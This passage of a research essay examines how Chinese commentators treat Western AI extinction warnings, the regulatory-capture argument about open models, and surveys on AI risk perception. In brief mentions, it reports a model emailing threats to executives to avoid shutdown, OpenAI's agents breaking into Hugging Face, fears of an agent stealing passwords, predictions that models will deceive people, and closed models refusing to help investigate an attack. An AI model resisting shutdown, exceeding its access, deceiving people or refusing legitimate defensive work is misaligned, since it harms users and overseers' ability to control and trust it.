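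The writer then cites figures from a talk by Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom. Closed and open models each handle about half the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Closed models bring in about 120 billion dollars a year and open ones about 30 billion, so an open model costs customers roughly a quarter as much for the same work. If American data centres could no longer run "unsafe" open models, their customers would have to pay the higher price.

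That law is the writer's prediction. None of the proposals the article lists would ban open models, and Altman wanted rules to cover only the most advanced systems. The prediction isn't absurd, since some open models are now close to the most advanced, but the article leaves out a step needed to support it.

Jinduan's writer shows no interest in whether AI is dangerous. He or she calls the story that AI must slow down because of the danger "half true and half false" (半真半假) and says it needs no discussion. The article lists no present harms either.

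Its account of the open-source camp is surprisingly close to that of Widder, Whittaker and West. Very little of the 30 billion dollars reaches the Chinese laboratories that make the models. Most of it goes to Nvidia and the American cloud companies that run them. The writer concludes that Sacks and Nvidia defend open models to keep the world's AI on American machines, and that both sides of the American dispute assume the United States must control AI's direction. Where the money goes is also a reason to doubt that the slowdown could stifle open source, because some of the richest companies in the world would lose money if it did.

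State media were less even-handed. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in English on 18 September, combines the capture argument with the containment reading and praise for Chinese openness. Liu Dian of Fudan University's China Institute told the paper that tests and audits would raise barriers that established companies can overcome and newcomers can't. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were turning a short-term lead into lasting institutional barriers. He also thought the timing suited Anthropic, since Amodei's essay appeared a day after Reuters reported the company's plan to raise 100 billion dollars in a share sale, and talk of responsibility could excuse slower growth.

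The reporters then cite Liang Huaixin, who studies national security at a Beijing university, as saying that the demands sound like safety measures but are really meant to preserve American advantage. The reporters describe open models as the alternative, citing a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads, more than American ones. They twice call concerns about AI safety legitimate and don't mention bias, surveillance or exploited workers.

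Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times and one of China's most widely read commentators, accepts much more of the danger. In Hu (2026), *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make slowing frontier AI a cage for China's AI"), he says he believes Amodei really wants to remove the risk of losing control of AI. But Amodei also wants to hold China back, and Hu sees no need to uncover that motive, because Amodei states it openly.

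The day before, Hu had written that American AI was becoming self-aware and showing signs of turning on humanity. He compared it to an enormous brain with a feeble body, shut in at home with nothing to do, while Chinese AI grew up healthily in factories, banks and hospitals. The comparison proves little, since a Chinese AI agent could misbehave in a factory too. Hu himself says that almost everyone he knows who uses the agent OpenClaw keeps it on a separate computer, in case it steals their bank passwords. He calls it nonsense to claim that Chinese open models are more likely to run out of control because users can alter them, but he gives no reason.

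A critical-AI researcher would find Hu much too alarmed. He can't use the distraction argument, because he thinks the danger is real and American.

### Whom these commentators cite

Chinese writers rarely name a Western source for the distraction argument, but they do name sources for the capture argument. The Global Times reporters quote Sacks's charge of regulatory capture to support their own case. They also mention the economist George Stigler, who theorized that industries seek regulation that protects them. On 14 September, Guancha relayed Sacks's remark that companies afraid of their own models could simply slow down on their own.

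European critics also reached Chinese readers. On 18 September, ifeng.com carried a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home that relayed a Reuters story about them. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, said it is no longer real regulation when a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. The French AI company Mistral accused market leaders of using the moment to push for rules that favour them. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, worried about open innovation.

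Nearly all of these people work for governments or companies, or invest in companies. Kersting is the exception, and either camp could make his complaint, because he objects to companies regulating themselves and doesn't ask for fewer rules.

Sacks is an odd ally for the Global Times because, according to Hu, he had recently told Bloomberg that China was only three to six months behind and that America must act at once. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado works, paid for a website opposing SB 1047 which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Americans who complain most about regulatory capture often use rivalry with China to avoid regulation, and Beijing Cultural Review's editors had criticized such people a year earlier.

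Guancha had published a more ideological article in July, when officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. *美国为什么想封禁中国开源AI* ("Why does America want to ban China's open-source AI?") blames Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rationalists, the online community that grew up around his writing. It says the rationalists worship AI almost religiously, treat every advance as a turning point for humanity, and give American protectionism a refined theory. It also cites the investor Bill Gurley, who thinks lobbyists may be presenting normal competition as a threat to safety.

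Rationalism is one of the seven beliefs in TESCREAL, and the Guancha article is probably the closest a Chinese text comes to combining Gebru and Torres's target with the capture argument. But Guancha's writers object to the movement because it puts America first, not because of eugenics. They also concede that worry about powerful AI has some basis.

They are wrong on one of their main charges, that the rationalists want a worldwide pause on open models but keep quiet about closed ones. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to all large training runs, with no exception for American companies or the American government.

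### The nearest Chinese texts to a combination

A search of Chinese commentary from early 2025 to October 2026 found no text that fully joins the two arguments by saying both that extinction talk draws attention from present harms and that it helps large companies suppress open models. Two texts from October 2026 come closest, in different ways.

Beijing Cultural Review returned to the subject in a podcast with Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. In the published interview, which the business site Huxiu reposted on 13 October, Huang describes both arguments and attributes them to different people. Developers of open models say that a few closed laboratories want to turn their own safety standards into a barrier for the whole industry. They think publishing model weights can also produce safety by spreading power more widely. Huang mentions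 an example that supports their view, in which investigators used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to find the evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Closed models had refused to help because they treated a request to look for the attack as a request to carry one out.

Huang then describes a smaller group of technically trained people who are more concerned with ethical issues such as fairness, labour and discrimination. They think catastrophe is so remote that talk of it belongs to "techno-theology" (技术神学), and that people should worry about how ordinary lives will change. Huang summarises the distraction argument accurately, but he names nobody who holds it and says the group has little voice in Silicon Valley. He doesn't suggest that the group should ally with the open-source developers.

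He is also fairer to Amodei than most. He agrees that companies are competing to define safety, and that a company about to sell shares has reasons to raise the danger first. But outside inspectors would restrain Anthropic too, and investors may not like to read that its product could get out of control.

Zhou Zhou, who writes the English-language newsletter China Tech Bite, comes closer to joining the arguments, but changes both of them. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, Zhou (2026) argues that the quarrel over whether to speed up or slow down hides a transfer of power to whoever gets to define risk. Within a week of Amodei's essay warning about humanity's future, Anthropic had announced a commercial partnership in which a branch of the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models, with each side expecting to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Accenture helps businesses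 adopt AI, and Anthropic would be paying it directly.

Zhou treats Nvidia the same way. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thanked Trump for seeing the alarm as a trick, but he had 89 billion dollars in quarterly data-centre revenue to protect. Zhou writes that the public's only choice is whether to believe these people when they accelerate or when they brake.

This is both a distraction argument and a capture argument, in which the debate about speed draws attention away from who governs AI. But in the introduction and the opening discussion of funding, Zhou doesn't mention open models, and discusses the public only in general terms, without naming specific harms. Zhou also writes in English for foreign readers, so the essay shows little about what people in China read.

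A 15 September piece in Guancha makes a related point, that both those who want to speed up technology and those who want to slow it down treat it as an end in itself and forget whom it should serve.

Two official texts contain several parts of the argument without combining them. In Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), staff reporters praise Chinese open models and describe a grave present harm, the American military's use of xAI's Grok to help strike some 2,000 targets in 96 hours. They also quote the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who called China overtaking America in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety or lost jobs. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak would recognise this as rivalry distracting from other harms, but the reporters use it only to show that American politicians demonise China.

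People's Daily Online (2026) interviewed Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, for an article that accuses Americans of hyping a Chinese threat to protect their companies' market share. Zhang lists misinformation, algorithmic discrimination and "potential autonomous risks" together as problems that no country can handle alone. On that view, talking about extinction does not distract from present harms, because both belong to the same set of problems.

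### What a Chinese author would gain and lose by joining them

On its own, the capture argument is a commercial complaint by one group of companies that another is rigging the market. Adding present harms would bring in victims who aren't companies, and so add a moral case for openness.

However, Chinese state media already make such a case, with different victims. Science and Technology Daily's reporters call Chinese open models affordable and accessible, and write that African developers widely use Chinese platforms to build AI for local languages. People's Daily Online mentions a translation system that helped earthquake relief in Myanmar. In these stories, the victims of closed AI are poor countries that can't afford it. This concern is real, and it suits Chinese diplomacy better than a discussion of biased algorithms, which would soon turn to Chinese ones.

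Joining the arguments would also strengthen the containment reading. A safety rule that burdens every open-weight model would fall mainly on Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the best ones, even if the rule did not name China. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) explains why a government might want such a rule, since officials can stop chips at a border but openly shared algorithms are much harder to contain. Yet Chinese commentators hardly need a theory of hidden motives, because Amodei asks for both chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay.

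Joining the two arguments makes some harms hard to mention. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the publisher can do nothing about it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using open-source image models to make sexual images of children. Deepfake pornography is among the first harms in Hanna and Bender's essay. A writer who wants open models free of restrictions has a reason to leave such harms out, and the Chinese texts that praise openness do not discuss them at length. Jinduan's writer puts "unsafe" in quotation marks and never considers whether any open model might be unsafe.

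The argument would also count against Beijing. If talk of losing control over AI is a distraction, then so are the warnings about it from the Chinese government and Hu.

The remedies are easier to reconcile than they seem, at least in principle. Ng has long said that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Under that rule, a bank is responsible for a biased loan decision no matter where it got the model, and anyone may publish model weights. Chinese law already tends toward this approach. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in China and exempt those that only do research. They require providers to prevent discrimination, but they also require them to uphold "core socialist values", a rule few Western critics would want.

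But much of what the critics object to happens before anyone deploys a model. Companies take artists' work to train it, pay people badly to label its data, and use a great deal of electricity. Only rules on development can address these harms, and such rules would raise costs for DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. A writer who wanted to keep both arguments would have to decide whether an open-source laboratory should also have to pay its data labellers properly.

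## How common the argument is in China: counts of coverage and expert views

Press articles and essays can show that versions of the distraction argument exist in China, but not how many people hold them. Searches found no count of how often Chinese texts use the argument. The closest is a study of how Chinese media received the kind of warning that Western critics call a distraction.

### How Chinese media received four Western warnings

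*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how 61 mainland Chinese sources covered four essays, each of which predicts superintelligent AI within a few years. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected the sources during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

| Essay | Main claim | Chinese articles | Estimated readers |
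|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
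| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, and there are defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussions took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, such as AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), wrote the best summaries, and large financial sites covered all four essays. State-linked outlets gave the essays much less coverage. The news site The Paper covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

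Duff classed 85 percent of the 61 sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what they reported. Duff doesn't say that any of the other nine or so dismissed the essays as a distraction, and even if all of them did, they would make up only 15 percent of the sample.

Duff also makes the stronger claim that the coverage was sympathetic, not just neutral, and some of it clearly was. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns for controls on chip exports to China and his essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

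Many readers would not have known what Amodei wrote about China. Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60 percent for coverage of AI 2027 and 18 percent for coverage of Amodei's essay. The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The original essays are freely available in China and some articles discuss the sensitive passages openly, so Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these choices without state instructions. Readers may also find the technology more interesting than the geopolitics.

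These cuts probably made the containment reading less common for a time, because readers who saw Amodei's warnings without his attack on Beijing had little reason to think he was trying to hold China back. Hu Xijin and the Global Times accused him of that in September 2026. Duff's study came out in May, so its finding that Chinese media had not systematically politicised the subject covers the months before those accusations.

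A more serious limit is that Duff looked for articles about four warnings, so the sample leaves out writers who thought none of them worth covering. It would miss a Chinese essay on underpaid data labellers that called all extinction talk a distraction but mentioned none of the four. Duff also doesn't report how often the 61 sources cited Western critics. So the study can't show whether Bender and Gebru are little known in China or just absent from coverage of people they disagree with.

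### The first days of AI 2027

An earlier survey that Duff cites looked at the first Chinese coverage of AI 2027, in April 2025. It describes nine items in detail: a news article, a Zhihu thread, two videos and five blog posts.

The news article came from AI Era, and both The Paper and the portal Sina Finance ran it. Its timeline of the scenario omitted everything about China. It ended with sceptics, including Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and the reporter Kevin Roose. An article that takes no position can therefore still relay Western criticism, and a count of "neutral" articles would not show this. But the criticism was that the forecast was unscientific and unrealistic, which is only one part of the distraction argument.

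Zhihu users were blunter. Some called the scenario semi-science fiction, and some suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Many resented its portrayal of China, and one warned against keeping the most advanced models closed. These complaints include early versions of the containment reading and the open-source capture argument. None of the objections in the survey concerns surveillance, bias or exploited workers. The blogger Liu Wei mentioned AI's energy use, but only as a limit on how fast AI could advance.

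Both studies found that writers often cut or blurred the passages about China, and attribute this mainly to self-censorship. Their audience figures differ. Two weeks after AI 2027 came out, some of the Chinese posts had only 24 or 105 views, although the Zhihu thread had passed 155,000. Duff's estimate of more than a million readers covers a much longer period and more outlets, so the figures can both be right.

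### A count that would answer the question

China lacks a count like the one in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language news from six other countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 keywords and found 921,057 links. After dropping aggregators and press-release sites, they managed to download 31,252 articles. They labelled 300 of these by hand to test whether a language model could identify articles that described an effect of AI. It scored 0.82, where 1 means no mistakes, so they used it to sort the rest, then used a model to classify the harms by type. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up most often overall, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use.

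A Chinese count could follow the same steps, with some changes:

- **Outlets:** Researchers would sample official newspapers, commercial news sites, WeChat technology accounts and academic journals separately, because their readers and editors differ. They would keep Hong Kong publications apart and begin in March 2023, when the pause letter appeared.
- **Search terms:** One search would pair 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") with 存在风险, 生存性风险, 末日论, 失控 ("loss of control") or 灭绝 ("extinction"). This would give the total number of texts on the subject. Another would look for the critics under their Chinese and English names, and for phrases such as 转移注意力 ("divert attention"). The word 安全 would bring in far too much about data leaks and state security.
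- **Coding:** A text would count only if it claims that extinction talk diverts something from present harms. Texts that merely accuse companies of exaggerating would go in a separate group.

Two further questions would then settle the grade:

| | Names a Western critic or work | Names none |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the argument itself | Direct citation | Parallel argument |
| Only reports what others think | Relay | Relay from an unidentified source |

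Coders would also have to account for copied articles, which show that the argument spread but not that each writer thought of it independently. For example, several of the first Chinese posts about AI 2027 gave its length as 76 pages, when it has 71, which suggests that their writers had copied one another.

The sample would need to be large. If 2 percent of Chinese texts on existential risk made the distraction argument, a random sample of 61 would contain no example about 29 percent of the time (0.98^61 ≈ 0.29). A random sample of 300 would contain none less than 1 percent of the time. If researchers read 300 randomly chosen texts and found no example, they could be 95 percent confident that the true share was below about 1 percent. The searches for Gebru's name in Chinese found nothing, but they can't support a similar estimate because nobody knows how many relevant texts they covered.

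### Home-grown doubts about AI

Reviews of Chinese expert opinion are a rougher guide to how common the argument is, because they collect quotations without counting them. They do show what Chinese sceptics complain about when they aren't reporting on an American debate.

Many of the complaints in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a review for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, are about waste. Provinces with little connection to the industry have rushed into AI, and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that duplicated projects could end in overcapacity and bad debts. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Others object to overpromising, including Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who says people exaggerate isolated successes and generalise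 from them.

Economists worry about AI's effect on workers. Nie Huihua of Renmin University says AI benefits business owners and not their employees. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that technological progress has no trickle-down effect on employment. Several experts single out migrant labourers, the kind of local victims missing from Zhang's article in Science and Technology Daily.

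Some of these complaints resemble the distraction argument, but they blame optimism about AI, whereas Hanna and Bender blame fear of it. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that public excitement about large models has pushed basic research to the margins. His institute works on a rival approach, so he has an interest in saying so. Other experts think the obsession with AI has drawn attention away from technologies such as blockchain.

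Fu overstates how widespread this scepticism is. Fu calls it the prevailing consensus and says a survey found most experts negative about large language models. This appears to be the survey that Zeng and Sun (2023) describe in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They ran it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and asked about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. About 77 percent of respondents favoured developing it.

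The technical doubts are better documented. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews statements by leading scientists and 63 research papers. Zhu compares China's success with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says the models use too much data and computing power, reason weakly, and don't know when or why they are wrong. Several of these doubts are less convincing now, because models have become much better at reasoning since the report came out in January 2025.

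Hannas and colleagues say Chinese and Western criticisms resemble each other because scientists in both places face the same problems and Chinese experts routinely talk to foreign colleagues. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, explicitly credits Gary Marcus with the view that ChatGPT's technical approach won't lead to real intelligence. Marcus criticizes what the technology can do, and the scientists in the report cite no Western ethicist. Most of them aren't trying to calm fears of powerful AI either, since they want to build general AI in some other way.

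State-adjacent experts often have still other worries. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discussed four translated texts in April 2024. In one of them, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong feared that ChatGPT would sway public opinion, leak government data, cause mass unemployment and divide the world into AI "haves and have-nots" under American dominance. These dangers are mostly near-term, but a critical-AI researcher would find national security far too prominent among them.

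### Senior scientists who warn of extinction

Zeng Yi, who led the 2021 survey, appears in both reviews of Chinese doubts. Hannas and colleagues describe his work on brain-inspired AI as an alternative to language models, and Fu mentions Zeng's fear that AGI will surpass humans. Zeng also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

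Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has warned of "existential risks" (生存性风险) from large models. He mentioned a case in which a model emailed threats to company executives to avoid being shut down. In 2025 he said that once such models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people".

The quotations from Zeng's speech and Yao's remark about deception come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence, and it chose statements that make such an agreement look possible. These statements show that some eminent Chinese scientists hold these views, but not that most of their colleagues do.

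At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng and Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, to Capitol Hill to discuss AI risk. Sanders began with lost jobs, children's mental health, privacy and elections, then asked whether AI really threatened humanity. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng replied that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

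Zeng then said, as Bender might have, that companies want people to believe current AI really understands, when it is only an information processing system. He thinks that misunderstanding could bring catastrophe even without superintelligence. Bender concludes from AI's lack of understanding that talk of extinction is hype, but Zeng sees it as one more reason for alarm.

Xue was more concerned with institutions. He called international efforts fragmented and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, and said it would be frightening if a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools while everyone else had nothing. His agenda therefore included both inequality and safety.

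Other senior scientists also warn about both near and distant dangers. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, was warning about algorithmic bias and deepfakes before ChatGPT appeared. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of these scientists, quotes a 2022 speech in which he treated loss of control as a present harm. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he benefits if people share his concern.

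Huang Tiejun, who signed the pause letter, compares some AI risks to the atomic bomb and others to pollution from chemical fertiliser, which builds up slowly and is hard to measure. He counts low-quality text from language models as the second kind.

Chinese experts' public statements may not reflect what they believe, because they rarely contradict the Communist Party and some may repeat a message they have been told to promote. According to the essay, they have considerable freedom when the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Most of the speeches it draws on were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they can hardly have been meant to reassure foreigners.

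### Loss of control in official documents

Western warnings had some influence on Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth, by signing the extinction statement and attending Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The clearest later sign is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The framework calls for human control at critical stages of AI systems and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential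 risks into policy considerations.

The same revision pays more attention to both catastrophe and present harms. The first version referred only vaguely to changing views of employment, while the second predicts a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. The second also warns, for the first time in an authoritative Chinese document, that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models.

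But the framework is not binding, and a long list doesn't show what officials will fund. Sheehan and Singer say that China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. If anything is drawing Chinese regulators' attention away from present harms, it is more likely to be censorship than extinction risk.

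Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that phrase but keeps his demand that AI remain "always under human control". In the same speech he encouraged open source and opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American policy. He evidently sees no conflict between accepting that AI could escape control and objecting to American restrictions.

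Specialists disagree about how much the speech reveals of Xi's views on AI safety. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts he means the same thing as Western safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing is taking safety more seriously because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Under either interpretation, a mainland commentator who calls all talk of losing control a distraction is now contradicting Xi.

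### Surveys that ask about near and distant risks

Few surveys in China have asked about both extinction risk and present harms, and searches turned up no survey of Chinese AI researchers newer than Zeng and Sun's. Only about 29 percent of their 1,032 respondents were AI scholars or developers, and Zeng and Sun recruited partly through WeChat, so the sample isn't representative. About 68 percent of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents mentioned loss of control most often, but most also worried about unemployment, the gap between rich and poor, or unfairness.

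For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 to rank the risks of AI. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, then misinformation, then existential risk. Political tension and wealth inequality followed, and bias by race, age or gender came second to last, above only the welfare of AI systems. The students ranked surveillance first even though they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid.

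The ranking only partly supports the distraction argument. Two present harms ranked above extinction, but bias, which is central to Gebru's work, ranked low. Elsewhere in the survey, only 17 percent of students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, compared with 68 percent in Zeng and Sun's survey. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. Zeng and Sun asked what strong AI would do, while a student in this survey could answer no because they doubted that such AI would ever exist.

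The wording of the survey question also undermines the 3 percent figure in Zhang's article. He presented it as the share of AI researchers who worry about existential risk, but the survey had asked them to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, so a researcher who feared both bias and extinction could give only one answer.

For the general public, the best evidence comes from Dong Ting's own centre at Tsinghua. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 2,000 mainland adults rated threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high):

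| Threat | Average | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 42% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 | 30% |

The respondents were judging threats to China, not to themselves, and the list did not include biased algorithms or underpaid workers. Still, uncontrolled AI worried them less than false information, and rivalry with the United States worried them most. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, a 2024 comparison of Germany and China, reports a similar result for misuse. Every Chinese participant gave the highest possible risk score to criminals misusing AI, well above the score for AI surpassing human intelligence. But the Chinese scores are so round that very few people can have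 taken part.

None of these researchers asked whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. CISS did ask about American intentions, and 79 percent of respondents said the United States was trying to contain China's development. Most Chinese readers therefore accept the main premise of the containment reading before they hear anything about AI safety.

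## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms: experiments and surveys

People who make the distraction argument, in Chinese or in English, assume that warnings about extinction make people pay less attention to present harms. None of the surveys in China tested that assumption. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

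### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments online between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ.

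Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them, which the researchers called capability. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording mixes up how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

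The headlines did alarm people. Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. If the distraction argument is right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
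|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Same people | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Same people | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Same people | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Same people | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

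The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will turn up a few striking differences by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than noise. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the distraction argument. After reading about extinction, people may have thought that a biased algorithm mattered less by comparison. But the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging from that experiment's figures, the true change in perceived impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4.

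### What the ratings leave out

The experiments show fairly well that a few alarming headlines don't make people think present harms are less serious. They are less informative about attention, because Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about immediate harms directly. If a headline about extinction had made someone forget about biased hiring, the question would have reminded them. A better test of attention would be to ask people to write, in their own words, what the government should do about AI, and count how many mention each harm.

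Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. The control group had lived through 2023 too, so many of its members would already have heard that AI might kill everyone.

More intensive exposure to extinction warnings can change people's views of extinction a good deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Edesess attacked in China Daily. The attendees' median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Soares co-wrote the book, and the audience had chosen to come. The survey covered only extinction and similar outcomes, so it can't show whether the audience left caring less about anything else.

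The biggest gap is between individual concern and what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a senator can remain just as worried about wage theft and still devote the month's only AI hearing to superintelligence.

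Hoes and Gilardi recruited nobody in China. Repeating the experiment there would be worthwhile, but researchers would need to choose the headlines carefully. Most Chinese adults already believe that the United States wants to contain their country, so an American warning might make them think about rivalry instead of extinction or present harms. Chinese officials also have more freedom than American ones to set priorities without following public opinion, so a sample of ordinary readers would provide little evidence about officials.

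### Laws, grants and news after 2023

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look at institutions. They split the distraction argument into several supposed effects, such as more investment in AI and laws aimed at future systems, and ask whether each effect happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so at least one of them has a stake in the answer.

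They make a good case on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, and the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than fear does. On legislation, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk, and signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content. This shows that lawmakers can still act on present harms, but without the long fight over the vetoed bill, the same staff and legislators might have spent those months on something else.

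Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an informal check from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp. The author looked for signs that present harms had lost attention since that spring:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British AI summit leaned the other way, with three of its four round tables on risk devoted to subjects related to extinction.
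- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen. In a statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero.
- Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before.
- The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, 1.1 million dollars over two years in August 2023, after 1 million over three years in 2021.

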